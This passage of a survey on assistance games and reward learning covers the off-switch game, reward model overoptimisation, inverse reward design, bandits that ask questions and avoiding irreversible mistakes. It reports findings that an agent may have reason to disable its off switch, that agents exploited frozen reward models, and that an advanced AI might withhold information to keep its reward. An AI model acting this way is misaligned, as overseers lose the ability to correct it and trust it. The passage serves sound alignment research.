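where $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what these overrides would cost if they were as random as lightning. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with $\pi'$, the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as it gets better for her. The robot should wait when its own doubt and the human's good judgement together outweigh the cost of her mistakes. If it has no doubt at all, it should wait only for a human who never errs.

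Higher stakes make asking more valuable, but the answer must also be more reliable. Suppose the king gives the genie the wrong answer with probability $q$ and the genie always obeys him. At $L = 100$, asking yields $8.5 - 14.5q$, which is better than acting without asking if the king is wrong less than about 28% of the time. At $L = 1000$, the threshold falls to about 14%, above which the genie should do nothing.

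*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a finding by Milli and colleagues that an agent acting on the preferences it infers can serve an imperfectly rational human better than one that follows her literal instructions. But the agent has to judge when she is mistaken, and it bases that judgement on the same estimate of her wishes that asking her was supposed to check.

A principal who reasons perfectly may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an agent who each see only part of the situation, and proves that the agent can then have a reason to disable its off switch even though the human is fully rational. For example, an office assistant might know of backup copies that the owner has never heard of. Her refusal to let it delete the originals would be reasonable, but mistaken given what the assistant knows. The assistant could mention the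 copies when it asks, but relevant information will not always be so easy to fit into a question.

The original game also treats the human as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act. Their model also assumes the robot's uncertainty instead of deriving it from learning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the results again for machine learning models that learn from a person's preferences, where the uncertainty comes from the learning itself.

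In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a robot a noisy estimate of what a customer wanted and varied how much it trusted that estimate. The customer gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched the real noise, which suggests that designers shouldn't make agents as doubtful as possible. Extra doubt made the robot more willing to wait but less able to pick an action worth proposing, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

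### Acting before the answer comes

The agent often has useful things to do before it asks. In 2020 Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with standard reward learning, in which one process learns the reward and a separate one optimises it. In an assistance game a single policy does both, so the agent can account for future answers when it plans.

In one example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the human likes, while she is busy elsewhere. A robot that had to learn the reward before acting would stand idle, and one whose learning phase was over would have to guess the filling. The assistance agent saves time by making the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling once she is available.

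In general, the agent should preserve option value, meaning its ability to serve any of the rewards the principal might turn out to have. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, observe that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. The robot has to start work before it knows most of its owner's preferences, so it should avoid actions that would make it harder to satisfy the ones it may later learn.

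They measure the damage an action does by

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0)\big].$$

Here $Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can still obtain under a candidate reward $r$ if it takes action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The formula averages over all candidates and counts only losses. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on keeping options open.

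Earlier methods, which aimed at agents with low impact, subtracted such a penalty from the reward itself. An agent of that kind avoids any plan that would have a large impact at some point, even if the principal would have approved it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. It can therefore begin an ambitious plan and pause at the step that would close off an option, which is the moment to ask. An assistant could sort a whole archive into files to keep and files to delete, then stop before deleting anything. (A later section takes up mistakes that no one can undo.)

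In the genie's case the impact of granting the wish is 0.05$L$, the same as the risk. With $\lambda = 1$ the genie would pause once $L$ passed 95, although asking is already worthwhile at 20. The penalty is a cruder guide than the value of information because it ignores the downside of asking and the benefit of an answer. But it is easier to compute, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned to it partly because methods for solving the full problem required too much computation.

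They also give a case where the agent has two conflicting sources. Alice tells her assistant to book the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are \$1 for nine hours, \$2 for five, \$6 for two and \$9 for one. Her words suggest a penalty of nine points per hour and one per dollar, and her habits suggest the reverse. If the assistant considers both readings equally likely and acts on the average, it books the five-hour flight, which has an expected penalty of 35 points and isn't the best choice under either reading. If it knew which reading was right, it could book a flight with a penalty of 18 points, so asking Alice is worth up to 17 points.

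### Caution without questions

An agent can also respond to doubt by avoiding whatever it is unsure about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built such an agent in *Inverse Reward Design*. It treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted, taking into account the environment she had in mind.

In their grid world, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, then deploys the robot on a map where 5% of the cells are lava, which she never thought about. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through. The other robot considers many possible true rewards, and it weighs each by how well the written reward would have served it on the test maps:

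$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

In this formula, $\tilde w$ lists the weights the designer gave to each kind of terrain, and $w^*$ lists the true ones. $\phi(\xi)$ measures how much of each terrain a path $\xi$ crosses, and the average is over the paths the written reward produces on the test maps. $\beta$ is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. Since the test maps contained no lava, rewards that penalize it fit the evidence as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot ends up fairly sure about the weight for grass but very unsure about the weight for lava.

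The robot still needs a way to use that doubt when it plans. The theorem about the average reward implies that maximising the expected reward would discard it. The robot instead samples plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them, choosing the worst separately for each cell it would enter. In the experiments it avoided lava much more reliably than the literal robot, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because the designer's reward now applied to the labels and was no longer linear in the raw readings.

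Planning for the worst case requires choosing what counts as zero reward, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each path with the average behaviour on the test maps, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a different kind of caution, in which the robot prefers states where the plausible rewards are similar.

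Caution protects a principal who is asleep, overworked or unable to judge, and it takes none of her attention. But it also makes the agent avoid good things it has never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to fixing this. A genie that planned for the worst case would choose the last column of the table and get 0 where a question would have earned 8.5. At $L = 10$ it would refuse a wish that it should simply grant, with no need to ask. Caution is the better choice when the risk is large and an answer is unavailable, too burdensome to get or too unreliable. It is also sensible while waiting for an answer.

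### The agent that is sure

All of these methods depend on the agent assigning some probability to being wrong. If it assigns none to $U$ being negative, the value of information is zero, and it won't ask however large the loss could be. An agent that is certain the king wants everything turned to gold would grant the wish whether $L$ were 1000 or a million, and if the king objected, it could only conclude that he was mistaken.

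An agent can be this certain unintentionally, because the true reward may be missing from the rewards it considers. More evidence doesn't help, since Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a prior that includes at least a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if their robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, it probably couldn't represent any reward close to the true one. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot that may depart from a person's orders in order to serve her better. If its model leaves out something she cares about, it keeps making mistakes however long it watches her.

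A genie that underestimates its chance of being wrong can do as much harm as one that has no doubt at all. At $L = 1000$ and a query cost of 1, the genie should ask if it sees more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Suppose the real chance is 5%, but the genie puts it at 0.05%. It then calculates an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the query cost, so it doesn't ask and grants a wish whose true expected worth is −40.5. The rule therefore needs good probabilities, and getting a large neural network to produce them is a separate research problem.

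## Why not learn the reward first and act afterwards?

An agent would never have to interrupt its principal if she could answer all its questions before it started work. Learning the reward first also lets people judge examples without a deadline and lets engineers test the finished reward model before anyone depends on it. There are several separate arguments against this approach, some much stronger than others.

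### Cases too rare to turn up in the data

Suppose that one decision in a million involves a particular kind of situation, such as a folder that a court has ordered a firm to preserve. Before releasing its office assistants, a software company collects human judgements on 200,000 randomly chosen decisions. The chance that this situation appears among them at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{200{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.2} \approx 0.18 .$$

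After release, the assistants make 100 million decisions between them, and the situation arises about 100 times. The reward model was most likely never trained on an example of it, so it may be wrong all 100 times. An agent that recognised the situation as unfamiliar could ask the principal once and apply the answer to the remaining cases.

The gap widens if there are many such situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each as rare as the first, which together make up 1% of all decisions. A sample of 200,000 decisions will include about 1,800 of the kinds. To include 99% of them, the company would need about 4.6 million judgements, almost all of them on ordinary decisions. Agents that asked once about each kind would need at most 10,000 questions, or one for every 10,000 decisions.

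This comparison is too favourable to the agents, because a company doesn't have to sample at random. Engineers can write rare cases by hand, or have people judge hypothetical behaviour before deployment, but this covers only cases that a person or a program can come up with. The reward model may also score a rare case correctly without an example. If it has learned from common cases that firms keep legal documents, it may well get the court order right. And an agent that is wrongly sure of its score still won't ask. The argument therefore holds for rare situations that the agent can recognise as unusual but whose reward it can't work out from more common ones.

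### Optimisation leads away from the data

A reward model learns from situations that some policy has reached. When a new policy optimises that model, it reaches different situations, and the model has to score them even though they are unlike the ones it learned from.

In one version of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward, and the agents maximised that part.

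Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a more demanding test. They first trained agents on nine games, gathering up to 6,800 comparisons throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have had an easier time because its reward model was finished from the start. But it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, which shows that the new agent had found loopholes in the reward model even though that model was trained on the first agent's whole history.

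Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. When comparisons kept coming in, annotators could rank an exploit lower once it made up a significant part of the agent's behaviour. That remedy suits a video game, but in an office the assistant would already have deleted many files before annotators corrected it.

Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*). In the railway example, one wrong value was enough to crash the trains, yet such a mistake may barely raise the average error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and one state makes up one in 2,000 of the examples, scoring it 1 instead of −1 adds only 0.001 to the reward model's average error on its data.

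Better coverage would help. If every state makes up at least a share $q$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, then no state's error exceeds $\varepsilon/q$. By the earlier bound for small errors, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/q$ per step. With $q = 1/2{,}000$, keeping this bound under 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000025. An office has far more possible states than any dataset has examples, so most states have no coverage, and the model's accuracy in them depends on how well it generalises.

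Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation against a fixed reward model gets stronger. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They optimised against each proxy either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which means drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

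As a measure of how far the policy had moved, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. The gain in gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

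The parameter $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its flaws reduce that benefit. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls, returning to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. With more data, gold scores were higher and declined less, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

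Developers can't avoid the problem by doing without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the second formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and finds that the formula fits well.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting data in $k$ rounds and training a new reward model in each. If the gain curve starts over each round, the total gain over a distance $d$ is $k$ times the gain over a distance $d/k$, so the peak gain is $k$ times as large and occurs at $k$ times the distance. They did not test this prediction, and they note that it can't hold for unlimited $k$.

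How much does more up-front data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a model in which the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that with $M$ comparisons, the average gain over the initial policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the agent can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data therefore buys 37% more.

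Their experiments covered the same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gain grew as the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a plain logarithm and 0.571 for a straight line. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula for that proxy.

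The factor $p$ matters when choosing whether to ask early or late. If one response in 1,000 is relevant to the prompt at hand, the limit for 300,000 up-front comparisons is the same as for 300 comparisons that are all relevant. However, Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses the pairs without knowing the prompt or the rewards. They leave adaptive choice to future work, so their bound doesn't apply to an agent that picks each question based on earlier answers.

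All of these experiments concern training, and fresh comparisons of the new policy's behaviour can repair much of the damage before anyone deploys it. Developers can also optimise less. By the formula above, $K$ should grow only as the logarithm of the amount of data. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against gathering all the data before training begins, but weaker evidence for asking the principal during deployment. They support asking during deployment if the agent keeps learning or planning after release, because the optimisation then continues with no annotator checking the results.

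### Wishes that nobody can write down in advance

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that writing one is routinely impossible, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200 leaves out exceptions that the parties intend. They don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

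Contracts have gaps because people don't think of every circumstance, because thinking of more of them takes too much effort, and because some circumstances are hard to describe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each cause has a counterpart in reward design, and conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to define the right reward for each.

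They also describe gaps that people leave in contracts on purpose. Two parties who could write a complete contract today may prefer to renegotiate later, when they will know more. This is the closest parallel to online reward learning, because the principal also postpones a decision until more is known. The drawback is that an advanced AI that expected its principal to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the current one.

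The paper's main example supports asking less than it first appears to. A robot has learned to move boxes across an empty room, and after deployment a vase stands in its path. Its reward doesn't cover vases, so it ignores the vase. A human mover whose contract also left out vases would walk around it without phoning her employer first, because she knows that people generally object to breakages and that she might have to pay for one. An agent could learn many such norms before deployment and then fill most of the gaps in its instructions without asking.

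Up-front data can supply general norms, but those norms don't fully determine what to do. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery, they care a great deal. A mover who knew every norm would still have to find out which situation she was in, and she could only do that during the work.

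Marklund and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They measure how many bits of information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to be safe. Their bound has the form

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times D,$$

where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it can bring about a given outcome if it tries. $D$ is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The first factor is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. She has to supply a long list of safe ones, so that at least one of them will be.

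Their simplest example sorts outcomes at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Say there are a million groups, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the agent should end up with a safe outcome at least half the time. Then $D$ is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of human work. At 300 bits an hour, 4 million bits would take more than 13,000 hours. If the agent already knew which group was attainable and could ask about that group alone, the bound would be 4 bits.

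The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within known clusters of outcomes, but not between them. They argue that the requirement would often stay enormous, because outcomes in the same cluster tend to be attainable in the same environments. Real preferences have more structure. The mover's norms, for example, apply in many rooms. The theorem is therefore convincing about wishes that follow no learnable pattern, but nobody knows what share of human wishes those are.

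Up-front data also goes out of date. Suppose each of an owner's preferences has a 2% chance of changing in any month. After three years about half will have changed, and collecting more data at the start would not have helped. Repeating the interview every few months would limit the problem, so this is a reason to collect fresh data, but not necessarily to ask questions in the middle of a task.

### A bandit that can ask

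*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) compares learning first with learning throughout in a problem simple enough to analyse in full. The problem is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, or arms, without knowing which pays best.

As an illustration, imagine that the office assistant orders lunch every day from one of $N$ caterers. Caterer $a$ delivers a hot meal with probability $\phi_a$ and a cold one otherwise. The owner likes hot food from this caterer to degree $\theta_a$ and cold food to degree $1-\theta_a$. The assistant knows neither number and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It sees which meal arrives but never sees how much the owner enjoys it. The expected reward from caterer $a$ is

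$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a),$$

which is high when the caterer usually delivers what the owner likes. Instead of ordering, the assistant can ask the owner about one caterer. She says yes with probability $\theta_a$, so a single answer is only weak evidence. A question earns a reward of −1 and uses up the step.

With 16 caterers, the best one typically has an expected reward of about 0.8, while a caterer picked at random averages 0.5. Asking a question therefore loses about 1.8 compared with ordering from the best caterer. The assistant has to ask because it has no other way to learn what the owner likes, but it should not ask too often.

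The first agent that Jeon and Van Roy analysed spends a fixed number of steps, $\tau$, gathering as much information as it can, then takes whichever action looks best. They proved that its regret grows at least in proportion to the number of steps $T$. However long the first phase is, some chance remains that the agent has settled on the wrong arm, and it never asks again, so it can't correct the mistake. If that chance is 5% and the wrong arm is worse by 0.1, the expected loss is 0.005 per step, or 5,000 after a million steps.

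If the owner's tastes stay the same, repeating the first phase at regular intervals doesn't help, because the burden of questions continues at a fixed rate even when the agent has almost nothing left to learn. If those tastes keep changing, any agent has to keep asking, and regular repeats look more reasonable.

**Thompson sampling**, a popular method for ordinary bandits, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. It works well there because trying a promising arm also reveals how good it is. Here a question earns −1 and every arm earns at least 0, so a question is never the best action, and the agent never asks. It learns nothing about the owner's tastes and picks arms uniformly at random forever, so its regret also grows in proportion to $T$.

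**Information-directed sampling.** The method that succeeds weighs what an action loses against what it teaches. At each step it minimises the information ratio,

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret of this step})^2}{\text{information gained about } \theta \text{ and } \phi}.$$

The agent can choose at random between actions, and some mixture of at most two of them always achieves the minimum.

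Suppose, as a simplified case, that acting on current beliefs loses $\Delta$ on average and teaches nothing new, while a question loses $c$ more than acting and yields $g$ of information. If the agent asks with probability $q$, the ratio is $(\Delta + qc)^2/(qg)$, which is smallest at $q = \Delta/c$. The agent therefore asks more often when it expects to lose more by acting on its current beliefs. With $c = 1.6$ and $\Delta = 0.16$, it asks in one step in ten. When $\Delta$ has fallen to 0.016, it asks in one step in a hundred, and it never stops asking entirely.

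Jeon and Van Roy proved that any agent's total regret is at most the square root of its summed information ratios times the square root of the information it gathers. With $|\mathcal A|$ as the number of actions, counting both arms and questions, they showed that for information-directed sampling the ratios sum to at most $33\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T^3}$ and the information is at most $|\mathcal A|\ln(4T)$. Multiplying the two square roots gives

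$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee covers only the long run. For 16 arms and 100 million steps, the bound is about 340 million, which is more than the agent could lose by asking a question at every step.

In practice, information-directed sampling did much better than its bound. Jeon and Van Roy compared it with learn-first agents on ten random problems with 16 arms each and averaged the results. The learn-first agents tried every arm and every question 100 or 500 times, in phases of 3,200 and 16,000 steps respectively, and in a significant number of cases they still didn't find the best arm. The longer phase included 8,000 questions, each adding about 1.8 to the regret, for a total of about 14,000 before the agent began to use what it had learned.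 The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

### What if the first phase can be longer?

The theorem against learning first keeps $\tau$ fixed as $T$ goes to infinity. A company that expects its assistants to make 100 million decisions would presumably collect more data than one that expects a thousand, and in ordinary bandits, collecting more data as $T$ grows changes the result.

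Suppose the agent tries each arm and each question $n$ times before it commits to an arm. It loses an amount proportional to $n$ during these trials. Its estimates are then off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so it may commit to an arm that is worse than the best by about that much, and lose up to about $T/\sqrt n$ in the rest of the deployment. If $n$ grows as $T^{2/3}$, both losses grow as $T^{2/3}$, which is already slower than the $T^{3/4}$ bound that Jeon and Van Roy proved for information-directed sampling.

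In their problem, regret should grow even more slowly. The agent picks a wrong arm mainly when the best two arms are within about $1/\sqrt n$ of each other. With rewards drawn at random, the chance of this is also about $1/\sqrt n$, so the average loss per step is closer to $1/n$. If $n$ grows as $\sqrt T$, total regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the same rate that information-directed sampling showed in the experiment. The two approaches therefore no longer differ sharply once the up-front budget can grow with the length of the deployment.

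Online learning keeps some practical advantages. The agent doesn't need to know $T$ in advance, which helps because nobody knows how long an assistant will be in use. It also stops asking about caterers that are clearly bad, whereas the learn-first agent studies the worst caterer as thoroughly as the best. This waste is tolerable with 16 caterers, but with millions of possible actions it could use up the whole budget. The bandit study shows that learning throughout can be more efficient, but it doesn't show that this prevents severe misalignment. No meal in the study can be worse than 0, so it provides little evidence about disasters.

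### When a finite dataset is enough

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) worked out exactly when up-front data is sufficient in one setting. A fixed model, the reference policy, writes $k$ candidate responses to each prompt. Each candidate is either acceptable or not, and is acceptable with at least some fixed probability $\gamma$. The learner gets a training set of $m$ prompts, each with $k$ correctly labeled responses. It must then pick acceptable responses to new prompts without asking anyone for help, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

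Whether an agent can learn the reward before acting depends on which reward functions could be the true one. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list of response pairs, each pair belonging to some prompt, such that every way of marking exactly one response in each pair as acceptable fits some possible reward function. Knowing which responses are acceptable in some of these pairs therefore reveals nothing about the others. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a finite training set is enough if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

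For example, suppose the owner accepts an action whenever a weighted sum of 20 features passes some threshold, and the weights are unknown. Then the dimension is at most 20. If her wishes in each new situation are unrelated to her wishes in any other, the dimension is infinite, and no finite dataset is enough.

Even when the dimension is finite, the obvious methods can fail, as three examples from the paper show.

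In the first, every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A is always acceptable, and B is acceptable for some prompts and not for others, with no pattern. Always picking A works perfectly and needs no training data. A learner could instead fit a reward function that scores each response as 1 or 0, then pick a response with the highest score. On prompts outside the training set, it may wrongly score B as 1, which ties with A, and pick B. This learner fails because it tries to learn when B is acceptable, which is impossible and unnecessary.

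The second example rules out every method that fixes a two-valued reward before seeing the candidates. The responses are numbered, and for each prompt all responses up to some unknown cutoff are acceptable. The reference policy offers the last acceptable response and the first unacceptable one, so picking the lower number is always right. But with many responses, any function that can only output 0 or 1 does barely better than guessing, because it can't score every response above the next one. The objection is weaker against current practice, because most reward models output a real number, and here a score that fell steadily with the response's number would work perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards would succeed in general.

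Pessimism means accepting a response only if it is acceptable under every reward function that still fits the evidence. This works in the second example, where only the lower-numbered candidate is acceptable under all the remaining functions. It fails in a third example, which is like the first except that A and B swap roles for one unknown prompt. On a new prompt, a pessimistic learner can't rule out that this is the exception, so it accepts neither response, even though always picking A would be wrong for only one prompt.

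A tournament always works when the dimension is finite. The learner trains only on pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable response, and learns to tell which is which. When a new prompt arrives, it compares every pair of candidate responses and picks the response with the most wins. Suppose at least one candidate is acceptable, $B$ are unacceptable, and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly. Each acceptable candidate beats all $B$ unacceptable ones, while an unacceptable candidate can beat at most the other $B-1$. The winner is therefore acceptable, however the learner judges the other pairs.

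Covering rare cases by sampling alone takes a lot of data, and the amount rises steeply as the tolerable error rate $\varepsilon$ falls. The number of candidates, $k$, must be at least $\frac1\gamma\log\frac2\varepsilon$, and a sufficient number of training prompts grows roughly as $k^2 d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the alignment dimension. If one response in five is acceptable ($\gamma = 1/5$) and the tolerable error rate is 1%, then $k = 27$ and $k^2/\varepsilon$ is about 73,000. For an error rate of one in a million, $k = 73$ and $k^2/\varepsilon$ is about 5 billion. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and a cleverer method might need fewer prompts.

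The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that new candidate responses come from the same reference policy. The learner only selects among that policy's responses, so optimisation never takes it outside the distribution it was trained on. A clumsy sentence and a deleted archive each count as one error, and $\varepsilon$ limits only the average rate of errors, not their severity.

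### Which deployments need questions?

Collecting data up front is a good choice for a narrow product with many similar users, such as a tool that suggests subject lines for emails. Next month's emails will look much like last month's, the tool picks among a few ordinary suggestions, and people's tastes have enough in common for a model to learn them. If the tool makes one bad suggestion in 10,000, then 100 million suggestions will include 10,000 bad ones, each of which wastes a few seconds of somebody's time.

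An assistant that can delete files might have the same error rate and still be unacceptable, because a few of those 10,000 errors could each destroy a firm's records. More up-front data helps only if developers can find or simulate the dangerous cases, or if those cases resemble ones already in the data. It doesn't help if the right action depends on facts that arise later, such as a new court order or a client's change of mind. Somebody then has to tell the assistant, and the principal may not think to do so unless the assistant asks.

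## Can asking prevent mistakes that cannot be undone?

In the lunch-ordering problem, a bad choice of caterer means one cold meal, and the assistant can order elsewhere the next day. But wiping the only copy of an archive is an irreversible mistake, because no later good behaviour can make up for the loss. An agent can't safely learn to avoid such mistakes by trial and error.

### Heaven or Hell

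In the simplest version of the difficulty, the agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. It can never leave either state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

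In a second world, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in before it acts, so however it chooses, its chance of ending up in Hell is at least one half in one of them. In that world, it loses about $T/2$ on average over $T$ steps. No algorithm can do better without further assumptions.

Ordinary regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error. In a standard bandit, for example, rewards are bounded and actions have no lasting effects. Other guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that somebody regularly resets the environment. Some avoid the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent permanently stuck in a bad state has no regret, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement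 Learning*, calls such states traps, and notes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Asking for help can prevent an irreversible mistake only if the agent asks before making it. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that could get stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. Their agent learned to avoid such states, and to call a person to reset the environment when it recognised that it was in one. On difficult manipulation tasks it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. Asking after the mistake suits a robot in training, because a person can pick the object up again, but a deployed assistant has to ask before it does something that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting an archive.

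### A mentor who answers before the agent acts

Plaut and his co-authors study an agent that can consult a mentor, who could be the principal or someone the principal trusts. At each step the agent observes the state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, it sees which action the mentor would take in that state before it acts. It never observes a reward, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. It should do nearly as well as the mentor while asking on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero. One question is enough to solve Heaven or Hell if the mentor knows the way to Heaven.

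Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start with safety alone. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability that action $y_t$ on input $x_t$ causes no catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers. With $\pi^m$ as the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

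$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Small risks add up when the objective is the product of the chances of staying safe at each step. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. Plaut et al. therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. An ordinary regret guarantee, which only requires the average per step to approach zero, is too weak. If the danger at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, the average shrinks but the total grows without limit, and a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

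In general, asking cannot prevent irreversible mistakes without constant supervision. Suppose that inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that this range is split into 10,000 equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section, so knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, and on average it causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 uses. A mentor knows the safe action in every section and never causes a catastrophe. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11}$, or 0.001%.

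The agent could have asked one question in each section, 10,000 in total, but a harder problem would have more and narrower sections. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries an algorithm makes grows more slowly than $T$, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This is true even if the agent knows every input in advance.

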